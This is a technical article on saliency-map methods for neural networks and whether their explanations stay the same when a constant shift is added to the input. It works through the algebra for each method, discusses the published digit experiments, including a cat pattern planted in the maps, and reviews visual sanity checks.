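# Testing whether saliency explanations survive a constant input shift, measured by rank correlation

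## What saliency maps are and what the shift test asks

A saliency map gives each input feature of a machine-learning model a score meant to show how much that feature mattered to one of the model's outputs. For an image classifier, the features are pixels, and the scores form an image of the same size that is brighter where the pixels mattered more. The input-invariance test evaluates the methods that produce these maps. An experimenter adds a fixed offset to all the data, adjusts the model so that its outputs stay exactly the same, and checks whether the map has changed.

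People want these maps because a neural network has too many parameters for anyone to tell from the weights why it gave a particular output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) presents maps for a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The scores were concentrated on a few pixels that looked like lesions, which a specialist might want to know when judging a borderline case. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) aims to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on the score of a class. In a linear model, where the score is wᵀx + b, the pixels can be ranked by the size of their weights in w. A deep network has no single weight per pixel, so every saliency method is a proposal for what to use instead.

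### Why there is no ground truth

Researchers can measure a classifier's accuracy against labeled test images, but they have no such labels for saliency maps. Determining the correct score for each pixel would require a full account of how the network arrived at its output. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) point out in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* that the map was supposed to supply that account.

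An image with d pixels has d unknown scores and only one output to constrain them, so infinitely many maps fit, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observe in their review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) give two absurd examples in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*. One map spreads the output evenly over all the pixels, and the other assigns all of it to the first pixel. In both, the scores are non-negative and add up to the output.

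Researchers have checked saliency maps indirectly, for example by corrupting the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how far the class score falls. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the score may fall only because the corrupted picture is unlike anything in the training data. Another check is to draw a box around the object and measure how much of the map lies inside it, but the surroundings sometimes contribute to the prediction too. In Sundararajan and colleagues' picture of a cabbage butterfly, the leaf also received high scores. They could not think of an empirical check that distinguished a faulty method from a faulty model or from the side effects of altering the image.

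Researchers turned to axioms to judge saliency methods. These are properties that any sensible method should have, whatever the right map is. Input invariance is one proposed axiom. Wang and colleagues caution that a method may satisfy the axioms and still explain nothing useful.

### The methods

Here f(x) is the output of interest, usually the score of one class, and ⊙ is multiplication feature by feature. A toy model from *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) helps distinguish the methods. Its two input features are x₁ = y + ε and x₂ = ε, where y is the quantity the model should recover and ε is interference. The model f(x) = x₁ − x₂ recovers y perfectly. If y is 0.5 and ε is 2, the input is (2.5, 2) and the output is 0.5.

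**Gradient.** The score of a feature is the slope of the output with respect to it:

∇f(x) = ∂f(x)/∂x

A feature's slope is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly. Simonyan and colleagues compute all the slopes with one backward pass through the network, take their absolute values, and, for a colour image, keep the largest of each pixel's red, green and blue values. In the toy model, the gradient is (1, −1) for every input. The second feature contains no information about y, but it scores as high as the first because the model uses it to subtract the interference. The gradient therefore reflects how the model extracts the answer rather than which features contain information about it.

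**Guided backpropagation.** *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg et al., 2014) introduced this method, which computes a gradient with an altered backward pass. Most image networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. An ordinary backward pass sets the gradient to zero at every ReLU whose input was negative in the forward pass. Guided backpropagation also sets to zero any value that is negative in the backward pass. The resulting maps are cleaner, but Wang and colleagues note that they cannot show which features counted against the output. In a linear model, which has no ReLUs, the method gives the plain gradient.

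**Gradient × input.** Here one multiplies each slope by the value of the feature:

x ⊙ ∇f(x)

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016), by Shrikumar and colleagues, interprets the product as a first-order estimate of how setting the input to zero would change the output. For the toy input, the scores are 2.5 and −2. A feature whose value is zero always scores zero, however steep the slope.

Those two scores add up to 0.5, the output of the model. This property is **completeness**, and Montavon and colleagues call a map that has it "conservative":

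Σ sᵢ = f(x)

where sᵢ is the score of feature i. A plain gradient makes no attempt at it. Gradient × input achieves it in the toy model only because that model has no bias term; for a linear model wᵀx + b the scores sum to wᵀx and miss the output by b. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues keep the word "attribution" for methods that aim at completeness, though in wider use an attribution and a saliency map are the same thing.

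**Integrated gradients.** Slopes have a weakness that Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate with a function of one variable, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). It climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the output is 1 and the gradient is 0, so both the gradient and gradient × input give the only feature there is a score of nothing. Their remedy is to start from a reference input x′, the **baseline**, walk in a straight line to the actual input, and average the slopes met on the way:

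(x − x′) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇f(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Each feature's score is its distance from the baseline times the average slope along the path. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is 1. The scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, which is a second form of completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points along the path usually approximates the integral to within 5 per cent.

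The baseline represents the absence of whatever the model detects. On this view, assigning blame always involves a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image for object recognition and a vector of zeros for text, and advise checking that the model's output for the baseline is close to zero, but the formula doesn't require these choices. The two baselines that matter for the shift test are the zero vector and the black image, which Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues define as an image with every pixel at the lowest value in the dataset.

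**Layer-wise relevance propagation.** This method, LRP for short, is easiest to define as a case of deep Taylor decomposition, the framework of Montavon and colleagues. They look for a root point x₀, an input near x at which the output is zero, and credit each feature with its share of the difference between the two. A root for a whole network is expensive to find, so they work through the network one neuron at a time, from the output back to the pixels. A neuron with inputs x, weights w and relevance R, its portion of the output, redistributes R over its inputs as

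w ⊙ (x − x₀) / (wᵀx) × R

LRP, in the version that the shift test uses, takes the zero vector as the root:

w ⊙ x / (wᵀx) × R

Each input to a neuron thus gets a share proportional to its weight times its value. Other roots give other rules, and Montavon and colleagues derive several that depend on which pixel values are allowed. The zero-root rule is closely related to gradient × input. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues state that the two are equal in networks built from ReLUs and max-pooling (a layer that keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood), while Wang and colleagues say only that they are equal up to a scaling factor, ignoring numerical stability. On the toy input, LRP again gives 2.5 and −2.

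**PatternAttribution.** Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues thought that scores like these mix up two things. The part of the input that varies with the answer they call the signal, and the part that the weights exist to cancel they call the distractor. Their method is a deep Taylor decomposition that learns its root point from data. For a linear neuron with output y, it estimates the direction a in which the inputs vary along with y, and then redistributes relevance by that direction:

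w ⊙ a × R, where a = cov[x, y] / var[y]

A feature scores highly only if the neuron gives it weight and it also varies with the neuron's output. In the toy model only the first feature varies with y, so a is (1, 0). The root point x₀ = x − a(wᵀx) is (2, 2), which equals the interference, and the scores are 0.5 and 0. They sum to 0.5, as the LRP scores do, so two methods can both satisfy completeness and still score the features differently. For a neuron followed by a ReLU, the estimate of a uses only cases where the output is positive. Estimating these directions requires a dataset as well as a network. For VGG-16, a standard image classifier, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues fitted them on half of the training images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This took three to four hours on four graphics processors.

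**SmoothGrad.** Gradient maps of deep networks tend to look speckled. *SmoothGrad* (2017), by Smilkov and colleagues, makes N copies of the input, adds fresh random noise εᵢ to each, and averages the maps:

(1/N) Σ ∇f(x + εᵢ)

SmoothGrad scores each pixel by averaging its gradient over many noisy copies of the image. The noise comes from a normal distribution with mean zero, and Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, suggest about 50 copies as a balance between quality and computing time. SmoothGrad is better thought of as a wrapper around other saliency methods, since it can average the output of integrated gradients or guided backpropagation instead of the plain gradient.

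### The test in words

Suppose two engineers store the same images of handwritten digits, drawn in white on black. One stores each pixel as a number from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the other uses a range from −1 (black) to 0 (white). Every pixel value in the second file is exactly 1 lower, but the digits look the same on screen.

Each engineer has a classifier suited to their own files, and the two classifiers give identical outputs for every digit. Such a pair is easy to build, because changing the first-layer biases of one network is enough to cancel the offset. A user picks one digit and asks both engineers which pixels led to the answer "seven". Since the digit and the answer are the same, if the two saliency maps differ, the difference comes from the storage format, which the user probably knows nothing about.

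Let m be the constant shift, a fixed vector that the experimenter adds to every input. In the story, m is a uniform shift, with the value −1 at every pixel. A patterned shift, such as a faint checkerboard, has different values at different pixels. Let f₁ be the original network and f₂ the compensated network, the copy whose altered bias cancels the shift, so that f₂(x + m) = f₁(x) for every x. A saliency method is input invariant under this shift if its map for f₂ at x + m equals its map for f₁ at x.

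Sundararajan and colleagues had already proposed a similar-sounding requirement, implementation invariance, which says that two networks with equal outputs on all inputs should get equal maps. That requirement keeps the input fixed and varies only the network's internals. The shift test changes the stored input values along with the network, so what a given value means also matters. The zero vector is a black image when pixels range from 0 to 1, but a white image when they range from −1 to 0, where black is −1 everywhere.

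### Where the test comes from

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues at Google Brain and the Technical University of Berlin introduced both the test and the term "input invariance" in a 2017 paper, republished in 2019 as a chapter in a book on explainable AI. They wanted a saliency method to reflect the model's sensitivity to changes in the input, and they chose a constant shift because it is a common step in preparing data. They showed the two maps side by side to decide whether a method had passed. In an appendix to their 2024 preprint, Zhou and colleagues noted that this judgement was purely visual and instead used rank correlation, which measures how similarly two maps rank the pixels.

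## What the algebra says each method must do under the shift

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues derive the bias change that cancels the shift. They also state whether each saliency method's explanations survive the shift, with a short reason. Steps below without a named source are derived here from the definitions.

### Building the compensated network

Take one neuron in the first layer of the original network, before its ReLU. It has weights w and bias b₁, and it computes

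z = w·x + b₁

If x becomes x + m and nothing else changes, z grows by w·m. That amount doesn't contain x, so it is the same for every image, and one can subtract it from the bias once and for all:

b₂ = b₁ − w·m

The neuron in the compensated network then computes

w·(x + m) + b₂ = w·x + w·m + b₁ − w·m = w·x + b₁

which is z again. With the same correction at every first-layer neuron, all the first-layer activations match. The later layers are identical in the two networks, so the outputs match too.

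The cancellation works for any input whatever, including ones that look nothing like the data. For every u,

f₂(u) = f₁(u − m)

Most of the proofs below use only this identity. Differentiating both sides at u = x + m gives

∇f₂(x + m) = ∇f₁(x)

A retrained network has different weights and in general doesn't satisfy the identity, so the proofs don't cover it.

The toy model f₁(x) = x₁ − x₂, which outputs 0.5 for the input (2.5, 2), shows how the bias offsets the shift. The patterned shift m = (1, 0) changes the input to (3.5, 2). Since w·m = 1, the bias goes from 0 to −1, and the output is still 3.5 − 2 − 1 = 0.5. The uniform shift m = (−1, −1) changes the input to (1.5, 1). The two weights cancel, so w·m = 0, the bias stays at 0, and the output is again 0.5.

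Quantus, a software library for evaluating explanations, includes a function that makes this bias update. Quantus accepts only a single number as the shift, −1 by default, so it can test uniform shifts but not patterned ones.

The table gives the verdict for each method when the bias correction is exact.

| Method | Map of f₂ at x + m, compared with f₁ at x | Uniform shift | Patterned shift |
|---|---|---|---|
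| Gradient | Identical | Pass | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Identical | Pass | Pass |
| PatternNet, PatternAttribution | Identical if the learned directions are the same | Pass | Pass |
| Gradient × input | Differs by m ⊙ ∇f₁(x) | Fail | Fail |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Same as f₁ with baseline −m | Fail | Fail |
| Integrated gradients, minimum-pixel baseline | Identical only if m is uniform | Pass | Fail |
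| Integrated gradients, baseline moved by m | Identical | Pass | Pass |
| LRP, zero root | Differs by m ⊙ ∇f₁(x) in ReLU networks, with biases counted as inputs | Fail | Fail |
| SmoothGrad | As for the method inside it, up to sampling noise | Same as that method | Same, if the noise width stays fixed |

### Gradients, guided backpropagation and PatternNet

The gradient passes the test because of the identity above. It still passes if we take absolute values or keep only the largest of each pixel's three colour values, because both operations start from equal numbers.

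Guided backpropagation needs a slightly longer argument because its map is not a true gradient. At each ReLU, its backward pass depends on the signs of the forward input and the value coming back. The two networks have the same weights and the same forward inputs to each ReLU. Their backward passes also start from the same output, so the backward values match at every layer down to the pixels.

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues describe PatternNet, a companion to PatternAttribution, as a gradient computation that replaces the weight vector w with the learned direction a in the backward pass. The layer-by-layer argument therefore also applies to PatternNet, provided both networks use the same directions. Those directions are learned from data, which matters for PatternAttribution below.

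### Gradient × input

Here the slopes stay the same but the factor in front of them does not:

(x + m) ⊙ ∇f₂(x + m) = x ⊙ ∇f₁(x) + m ⊙ ∇f₁(x)

The map changes by exactly m ⊙ ∇f₁(x). A feature keeps its score only if its shift is zero or its slope is zero.

Shifting the white-on-black digits by −1 moves the scores from the digit to the background, although the network's output does not change. Before the shift, a white pixel's score is its slope and a black pixel's score is zero. After the shift, a white pixel's score is zero and a black pixel's score is minus its slope. *SmoothGrad* points out that the same defect appears within a single encoding. If black is stored as 0, multiplying by the input can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

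An experimenter can even make every score in a chosen image's map zero by setting m = −x. In the toy model, that shift is (−2.5, −2), and the bias becomes 0.5. The stored input is then (0, 0) and both scores are zero, but the output is still 0.5.

Comparing the sum of the scores before and after the shift does not reliably detect the problem, because the sum changes by m·∇f₁(x), which can be zero even when every score changes. For example, under the uniform shift of −1, the toy scores go from (2.5, −2) to (1.5, −1), and both pairs sum to 0.5.

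### Integrated gradients and the moving baseline

Let x′₁ be the baseline for the original network and x′₂ the baseline for the compensated one. The map of the compensated network at x + m is

(x + m − x′₂) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇f₂(x′₂ + α(x + m − x′₂)) dα

Now substitute ∇f₂(u) = ∇f₁(u − m) and write r for x′₂ − m. The expression becomes

(x − r) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇f₁(r + α(x − r)) dα

This is the integrated-gradients map of the original network, computed from baseline r. If the baseline moves with the data, so that x′₂ = x′₁ + m, then r equals x′₁ and the two maps are identical. They remain identical when a finite sum replaces the integral, as long as both sums use the same number of steps.

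The converse follows from completeness. The original map sums to f₁(x) − f₁(x′₁) and the map after the shift sums to f₁(x) − f₁(r), so the maps must differ if the network has different outputs at x′₁ and r. For any two distinct points, some network gives them different outputs, so a baseline that does not move with the data will fail the test for at least one network.

A particular network can still pass by chance. If f₁ does not depend on any feature in which r and x′₁ differ, those features score zero from either baseline and the rest of the map is unaffected. Equal outputs at the two baselines are not enough. In the toy model with a zero baseline and a uniform shift of −1, r is (1, 1). The output is 0 at both (1, 1) and (0, 0), but the maps are (1.5, −1) and (2.5, −2), respectively.

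**The zero baseline** stays at zero when the data move, so r is −m. For the digits shifted by −1, the first map therefore compares the digit with a black image, and the second compares it with a white one. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they measure different things even though the user specified "zero" both times.

**The minimum-pixel baseline** sets every pixel to the lowest value in the dataset, c. A uniform shift by k turns c into c + k, so the baseline moves as required. A patterned shift makes the method fail, because the baseline would have to become c + mᵢ at each pixel i, but the rule still gives every pixel the same value. For example, if black is 0 and the shift adds 0.3 on alternate squares of a checkerboard, the lowest value remains 0 because the other squares still contain black pixels. A black pixel on a raised square is now 0.3 above its baseline and receives a score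 wherever the average slope is not zero, so the checkerboard appears in the map. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues used a checkerboard on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to make the black-image baseline fail.

Other baselines do follow every constant shift. They include each pixel's lowest value across the dataset, the mean training image, and any single training image, provided it comes from the same files as the input.

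In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) state a closely related axiom called affine scale invariance. It requires a feature's score to stay the same when the function, the input and the baseline all change together to a new zero point or unit. In their example, a temperature feature should get the same score whether the model takes it in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit also changes the size of a degree, whereas converting Celsius to kelvin only adds 273.15. A baseline at the freezing point of water therefore has to change from 0 in Celsius to 273.15 in kelvin, because a baseline left at 0 would compare the input with absolute zero.

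The condition on the baseline applies to Baseline Shapley as well as integrated gradients. Baseline Shapley, which Sundararajan and Najmi also study, runs the model on mixtures of the input and the baseline, and scores a feature by its average effect when it switches from its baseline value to its actual one. If the baseline also moves by m, so does every mixture. The compensated network then has the same output on each mixture as the original had, so all the scores agree.

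### Root points in LRP and PatternAttribution

Above the first layer, the two networks have the same weights and activations, so under LRP each first-layer neuron receives the same relevance R in both. Any difference between their LRP maps must arise in the last step, from the first layer to the pixels.

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues treat a bias as one more input neuron with a constant value. The denominator in the zero-root rule is then z, which the shift does not alter, and pixel i gets

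wᵢ(xᵢ + mᵢ)R/z = wᵢxᵢR/z + wᵢmᵢR/z

The last term is the change. In a network of ReLUs and max-pooling, R/z is the slope of the output with respect to z, so summing the changes over all first-layer neurons gives mᵢ times the gradient at pixel i, the same error as in gradient × input. The relevance assigned to the bias changes by the opposite amount, so the total relevance stays the same. If the denominator leaves out the bias, as in the formula that Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues print, the shift changes it from w·x to w·x + w·m, and scores can become very large when that sum is close to zero.

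The zero root is to blame for this, not the backward propagation of relevance. In the general rule the numerator is w ⊙ (x − x₀), and a root x₀ that moves by m leaves it as it was. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues also discuss the w²-rule, which for one neuron gives the scores

(w ⊙ w)/(w·w) × R

The w²-rule does not use pixel values, so an LRP variant that applies it in the first layer passes under any constant shift. A test result for "LRP" therefore means little unless the first-layer rule is specified.

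For a linear neuron, PatternAttribution's learned direction a is cov[x, y]/var[y], and a covariance ignores added constants:

cov[x + m, y] = cov[x, y]

The shift doesn't change the direction or the scores w ⊙ a × R, so the method passes for both uniform and patterned shifts. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues call it input invariant "by construction".

For neurons followed by a ReLU, the published formula does not quite support that claim. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues there use a direction proportional to

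E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y]

where E₊ is the average over cases with positive y and E is the average over all cases. Putting x + m in place of x leaves an extra term:

m(E₊[y] − E[y])

If y is sometimes negative, its average over the positive cases is higher than its overall average, so the term is not zero and the learned direction tilts towards or away from the shift.

The tilt can be large in the toy model. If a ReLU follows the model, y is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and ε is independent of y with mean zero, the formula gives a = (1, 0), and the scores for y = 0.5 are (0.5, 0). Shifting both features by −1 and re-estimating a from the shifted data gives a = (−0.5, −1.5), and the scores become (−0.25, 0.75). The feature that carries no information about y now has the higher score.

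One easy repair is to reuse the original network's directions for the compensated network. Another is to replace E[y] with E₊[y], which turns the expression into a covariance within the positive cases and removes the extra term. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues found identical PatternAttribution maps in their experiments, which is consistent with either repair. PatternNet uses the same directions, so it needs the same repair. Only the first layer can be affected, because the inputs to later layers do not shift.

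### SmoothGrad

Adding the same noise ε to x and x + m leaves the difference between them at m, so the method SmoothGrad is applied to passes or fails on each noisy copy just as it does without noise. SmoothGrad therefore passes when applied to the plain gradient but fails when applied to gradient × input, where the two saliency maps differ by m times the smoothed gradient.

SmoothGrad gives exactly the same map before and after the shift only if both runs use the same random draws. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) distinguishes the expected SmoothGrad map, which averages over the whole noise distribution, from the empirical map, which averages over a finite sample. Two runs with separate draws have the same expected map but different empirical ones. With 50 noisy copies per run, the typical difference at a pixel is √(2/50), or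 0.2, times the standard deviation of that pixel's gradient across noisy copies. Two runs on the original network would differ by just as much, so this difference is not evidence that SmoothGrad fails the test, and fixing the random seed removes it.

Some shifts also change the width of the noise. *SmoothGrad* defines the noise level as the standard deviation σ divided by the range between the lowest and highest pixel values, and recommends 10 to 20 per cent. A uniform shift moves both ends of the range equally, so σ does not change. A patterned shift can widen the range. If an image runs from 0 to 1 and a checkerboard adds 0.3 to some white pixels but not to all the black ones, the range becomes 1.3. At a noise level of 15 per cent, σ then rises from 0.15 to 0.195, and the second map averages the gradient over a wider neighbourhood. Even SmoothGrad applied to the plain gradient would fail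 in this case, unless the experimenter reuses the original value of σ.

### Where the bias correction needs care

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues derive the correction for a neuron with its own weights and bias. They describe using a multi-layer perceptron for their digit experiments, and every first-layer neuron in that network fits this case. Many image networks are built differently, and the conditions below are original derivations for those networks.

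Some networks have no first-layer bias to change. According to *Replacing nn.Conv2d with standardized convolutions but keeping weight values*, a thread on the forum for the neural-network library PyTorch, the convolutions in the image classifier ResNet-18 have no biases, while those in the older AlexNet do. The experimenter can add the missing bias. A reply in another thread, *How to add bias=True in lienar layer*, copies the trained weights into a new layer and sets the new bias to zero, which leaves the function unchanged. The experimenter can then change that zero to −w·m. If batch normalisation follows the layer, the experimenter can instead raise its stored mean by w·m, which has the same effect because batch normalisation subtracts that mean from the layer's output.

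If the original network has no biases in any layer, the compensated network will generally need one. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth point out in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* that a network without biases always outputs zero for a zero input. The compensated network must satisfy f₂(0) = f₁(−m), so it needs a bias in at least one layer if f₁(−m) is not zero.

The added bias also makes two previously equivalent methods give different results. Hesse and colleagues prove that, in bias-free networks of the usual ReLU type, gradient × input equals integrated gradients with a zero baseline. They trained AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with and without biases. The two methods' maps differed on average by at most 1.2 per cent without biases, because the integral is approximated, and by 79 to 98 per cent with them. Compensating for a shift usually adds biases to a bias-free network,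 so both methods can fail the test, but in different ways.

Many convolutional layers use zero padding, a border of zeros around the image that lets a filter be centered on the edge pixels. The shift changes the image but not this border. At a corner, a 3 × 3 filter covers four real pixels and five padding zeros. A uniform shift k adds k times the sum of the four weights over real pixels to the activation, while the bias correction subtracts k times the sum of all nine weights. The activation is therefore off by k times the sum of the five weights over the padding.

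With one pixel of padding and such a filter, this affects 108 of the 784 positions in a 28 × 28 digit, or 14 per cent. It affects only 1.8 per cent of positions in a 224 × 224 photograph, but later convolutions spread the error inwards. For a uniform shift, filling the border with k instead of zero corrects the error because the padding then shifts with the image.

**Shared biases.** A convolution applies the same filter and adds the same bias at every position. The correction needed at a given position is w·m, taken over the part of m that the filter covers there. If m is uniform, or differs only between the red, green and blue channels, the correction is the same everywhere (padding aside) and one bias can provide it. A checkerboard generally needs different corrections at different positions, which one bias cannot provide. The exception is a pattern that repeats at exactly the filter's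 stride, because the filter then always covers the same piece of it.

PyTorch expects one bias value per filter in a convolution. In *Manually adding biases to convolution gives wrong results*, a user who wants a bias with more dimensions adds the values by hand after the convolution. The results match the built-in version in 64-bit arithmetic but not in 32-bit. Such rounding differences are usually tiny, but one can push an activation across zero, switching a ReLU on or off and changing a gradient. An experimenter should compare the two networks' outputs before comparing their saliency maps.

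**Vision transformers.** A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, multiplies each patch by a matrix E, and adds a bias b shared by all patches. In the standard design it also adds a learned position embedding pₖ, a vector that belongs to position k. The network therefore starts from

Exₖ + b + pₖ

for each patch xₖ. If the shift is the same in every patch, changing b to b − Em cancels it. If the shift varies from patch to patch, one can change each embedding instead, from pₖ to pₖ − Emₖ, where mₖ is the part of the shift that falls on patch k. A standard vision transformer can thus cancel any patterned shift exactly, which a convolution with shared biases cannot do. Patches that don't overlap need no padding either. The method does require position vectors that the network adds to the patches. Some transformers encode position only inside the attention layers, and those can cancel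 a shift only if it is the same in every patch.

### Subtracting the shift in a separate layer

Adding a layer that computes u − m in front of the original network avoids all these conditions. The combined network is f₁(u − m), which is the definition of f₂. This works for any architecture and any constant shift, and padding is not a problem because the network adds it after the subtraction. Such layers are not unusual. For example, the network a user posted in *What is the meaning of the mean_shift?* begins by subtracting a mean from its input.

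Gradients and integrated gradients give the same maps for this network as for one with corrected biases, because they depend only on the function the network computes. Gradient × input does too, if its input is the stored values u. If the software instead uses the values after the subtraction layer as the input, it explains the original network on the original data, so every method passes and the test is uninformative.

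LRP can give different answers for the two constructions, even though the two networks are equal on every input. In the toy model with a uniform shift of −1, the stored input is (1.5, 1) and the output is 0.5 under both constructions. With the correction in the bias, which here is zero, the zero-root rule gives (1.5, −1), and LRP fails the test. With a subtraction layer, the rule first assigns (2.5, −2) to the values after the subtraction, each of which comes from a single stored pixel. If the rule leaves the bias out of the denominator, that pixel receives all the relevance (unless its stored value is zero, where the rule divides zero by zero). The final map is then (2.5, −2), and LRP passes. If the bias counts as an input neuron in the subtraction layer, it receives part of the relevance, the map becomes (1.5, −1), and LRP fails again.

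Sundararajan and colleagues had already identified the underlying weakness. Ordinary derivatives obey the chain rule, so they are the same however a programmer divides a function into steps. LRP and DeepLIFT, a related method that compares activations with those for a baseline input, use finite differences, which do not generally obey the chain rule. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues likewise report in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2023) that methods with their own backward rules often have trouble with modern types of layer.

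Guided backpropagation can also give different scores for the same function, depending on how the network is written. For example, f(x) = x can be written as one linear neuron, which gets a score of 1 everywhere, or as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). In the second form, only the second ReLU is active at x = −1. The gradient reaching it from the output is −1, and guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero, so the score is 0 even though the true slope is 1.

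Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues go further and suggest that gradients, guided backpropagation and PatternNet would all fail for networks with different weights, even if the predictions were identical on every input. They are right about guided backpropagation, as the example shows, and PatternNet's backward pass depends on the individual layers in the same way. But the claim is wrong for the gradient, because two functions that are equal everywhere have the same gradient wherever it exists, whatever weights produce them. The gradient can differ only if the networks disagree on some inputs near the image, as a retrained network and the original generally do.

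## The first experiments, judged by eye, and whether the eye can judge them

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues ran the shift test on a small classifier of handwritten digits. They describe it as a multi-layer perceptron with three layers of 1,024 ReLUs each, but in one sentence of the paper they call it a convolutional network. They trained it on MNIST for ten epochs, with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white, and then shifted every pixel by −1. The original and the compensated network are both 98.3 per cent accurate. Other classifiers were already more accurate on MNIST, but the test doesn't need a better network because the algebra holds for any weights.

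The first experiments showed each method's map from the original network beside its map from the compensated one. They then used two patterned shifts, a checkerboard and a hand-drawn picture of a cat. The table shows whether the two maps looked the same.

| Method | Uniform shift of −1 | Checkerboard | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Same | Not reported | Not reported |
| Guided backpropagation | Same | Not reported | Not reported |
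| PatternNet | Same | Not reported | Not reported |
| Gradient × input | Different | Different | Different |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Different | Different | Different |
| Integrated gradients, black-image baseline | Same | Different | Different |
| LRP, zero root | Different | Different | Different |
| PatternAttribution | Same | Same | Same |
| SmoothGrad | As for the method inside it | Not reported | Not reported |

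Every reported result agrees with the algebra. The pictures for the two patterned shifts cover only the methods that aim at completeness.

Under the checkerboard shift, the squares appear in the map of every method that fails. Someone who saw only the compensated network's map would conclude that the network uses a grid to recognise digits.

### How to put a cat into a saliency map

For the cat, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues started from the map they wanted and worked back to the shift. Let x be one particular digit and s the target map, here the drawing of the cat. Gradient × input gives the compensated network the map (x + m) ⊙ ∇f₁(x). Setting this equal to s and solving for m gives

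m = s / ∇f₁(x) − x

where the division is pixel by pixel. With this shift the map would show the cat and nothing else. But the stored image would no longer look like a digit, because x + m equals s / ∇f₁(x), which is huge wherever the slope is close to zero. They therefore clipped every entry of m to between −0.3 and 0.3, which keeps the digit visible.

According to the formula, a white pixel, stored as 1, keeps between 70 and 130 per cent of its original score after the clipped shift. A black pixel starts with a score of zero and can reach at most 0.3 times its slope, always with the same sign as the target. The part of the cat on the background is therefore at most 30 per cent as strong as a pen stroke with the same slope, which is still enough to see.

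The equation is for gradient × input, but the cat also appeared in the maps from LRP and from integrated gradients with either baseline. It did not appear in the map from PatternAttribution.

The same m is added to every image in the dataset, but the equation uses the slopes at only one digit. Another digit has different slopes, so its map would show a distorted cat or perhaps no recognisable cat. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues also note that many of the methods would have passed if the data had first been normalised to cancel this exact shift. Subtracting the mean training image would do so. They do not consider this a general solution, because such normalisation would not cancel every other transformation.

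### Pictures without a score

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues compared the maps without a similarity score and did not specify how much two maps could differ and still count as identical.

This hardly matters for a cat on top of a digit, but it makes "identical" vague. For example, the paper reports identical maps for SmoothGrad around the plain gradient. Unless both runs used the same random noise, the two maps cannot have been numerically equal, so "identical" must mean too similar to tell apart. Subtracting one map from the other would have shown whether they were equal in each case.

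They write that a person inspecting an image classifier's map would notice the cat, but that it is unclear how anyone would notice the same manipulation, or an accidental fault, in a model for audio or text. They add that attribution is most needed in these cases. In a sound recording, the equivalent of the cat would be higher scores for certain frequencies at certain moments, and few people could tell that those scores were wrong.

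Researchers had already worried about judging image maps by eye. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) observes that people assess a heatmap by comparing it to their own idea of what is relevant, and calls for an objective measure. The shift test partly avoids this problem because the viewer has to decide only whether two maps are the same, not whether either is right. But a viewer who expects to see a digit may find its outline in both maps and stop comparing them.

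### Edge detectors and random networks

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) shows how misleading an outline can be. It compares saliency maps for Inception v3, an image classifier, with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no training data and no classifier, so it cannot explain a classifier's decision. Yet its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation, and the edges often fell on parts of the image that seemed relevant to the class.

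They attribute the likeness to convolution, using a network with a single 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU at each position and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the nine ReLUs around it are active. In a flat region the same ReLUs are active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant there. Near an edge the pattern of active ReLUs changes, so the gradient changes too. The map therefore shows edges even if the filter's weights are random.

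Reviewers for NIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), raised some doubts about this comparison. One thought the maps were only somewhat similar to the edge detector's output, and that the remaining differences could reflect the model. Another said some likeness is to be expected because neural networks process edges themselves. A third pointed out that a one-layer convolutional network is little more than an edge detector, so a map of edges might explain it correctly. These objections are fair. The resemblance shows only that a viewer can't tell from a plausible picture whether the method used the model at all.

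The model randomisation test gives stronger evidence, because it changes the model and keeps the image the same. Adebayo and colleagues started with a trained network and replaced its weights with small random numbers, first in the output layer, then in the layer below as well, and so on down to the input. After each step they computed the map again and compared it with the original. They ran the test on an Inception v3 network for ImageNet, which took 17 steps to randomise, and on smaller networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in all the others.

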